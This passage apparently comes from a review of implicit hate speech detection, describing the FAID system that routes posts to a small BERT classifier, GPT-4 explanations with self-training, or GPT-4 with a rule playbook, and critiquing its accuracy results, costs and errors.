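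BERT trained on Latent Hatred flagged more of the hateful posts than Qwen with MetaTox and raised only slightly more false alarms. MetaTox has the advantage on unfamiliar data. When BERT was trained on ToxicSpans instead, it correctly classified only 40% of the Latent Hatred posts.

### FAID and adding knowledge only where needed

If added text helps with some posts and harms others, a system could add it selectively. Wang and colleagues designed FAID, their system for sorting posts, to do this.

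- **Shallow posts**, whose meaning is plain, go to a small BERT classifier with no added text.
- **Targeted posts**, which contain a clue such as a person or event, receive an explanation from GPT-4. A BERT classifier reads the post and explanation together. It learns from a few labelled examples, then labels the test posts itself and trains further on the labels that several versions of it agree on.
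- **Context-dependent posts** go to GPT-4 with a "playbook", a set of written rules for inferring the missing situation. Before testing, language models revise the rules by trying them on ten labelled posts and examining the mistakes.

FAID had an accuracy of 82.3% on SBIC and 69.6% on Latent Hatred, compared with 75.4% and 64.5% for GPT-4 alone. It needed only a few dozen labelled posts. Another system, DuPL, in which language models generate opposing arguments about what a post might imply, had lower accuracy than FAID on both corpora but a higher F1 on Latent Hatred (74.0, compared with 71.5 for FAID).

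Wang and colleagues then tested every method on every kind of post. Each cell shows accuracy on SBIC, then on Latent Hatred, with the method FAID selects in bold.

| Kind of post | Small classifier | Explanation and self-training | GPT-4 with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | **81.6 / 63.7** | 75.2 / 52.6 | 88.8 / 71.0 |
| Targeted | 66.6 / 60.4 | **84.5 / 81.2** | 81.6 / 72.5 |
| Context-dependent | 66.2 / 60.4 | 71.3 / 63.9 | **80.9 / 68.1** |

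Explanations with self-training did about 18 and 21 points better than the small classifier on targeted posts but worse on shallow ones, which fits the idea that a post with a plain meaning doesn't need an explanation. However, each method changes several things at once. The targeted method adds both GPT-4's explanation and extra training on the test posts, so the gain could come from either. Wang and colleagues don't report a test of self-training without the explanations, which would separate the two effects.

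The playbook comparison has the same problem, because it also replaces BERT with GPT-4 as the judge. Under one of its rules, GPT-4 must treat the context it has guessed as real, so a plausible but invented situation can decide the label.

Sorting posts is useful mainly because it saves time and language model calls. GPT-4 with the playbook did better than the small classifier even on shallow posts. FAID makes about 0.7 language model calls per post, which suggests that roughly 30% of posts are shallow. If so, using the playbook for every SBIC post would give an accuracy of about 83 or 84%, slightly higher than FAID's. But FAID handles a shallow post in about 0.04 seconds, while the playbook can take from a few seconds to tens of seconds. FAID averaged 1.84 seconds per SBIC post, while DuPL averaged 6.40 seconds and 2.47 calls.

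The sorting was correct for 81% of SBIC posts and 85% of Latent Hatred posts, and correcting it by hand raised the accuracy of hate detection by only about half a percentage point. When Wang and colleagues used a weaker sorter that was right about half the time, detection accuracy on SBIC fell to 51.9%. Wrong sorting alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because every method in the table scored at least 66% on every kind of SBIC post.

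The choice of language model mattered more than perfect sorting. FAID's accuracy on SBIC fell to 72.9% when Gemini 2.5 replaced GPT-4, and to 69.1% when Llama 3 8B did. Part of each drop must come from how well the models judge the context-dependent posts, so the drops don't measure the quality of the explanations.

Two of FAID's published mistakes show what an explanation can miss. The annotators labeled "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" hateful because they took it as an allusion to the persecution of minorities. If the speaker and listener aren't identified, a holiday is a reasonable interpretation. The other mistake involves a Chinese comment that a woman who was promoted quickly must really know how to communicate with male bosses. Like the hiring sentence, it implies that a woman didn't earn her job. FAID classified it as harmless, which Wang and colleagues attribute to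 positive workplace words such as "promoted".
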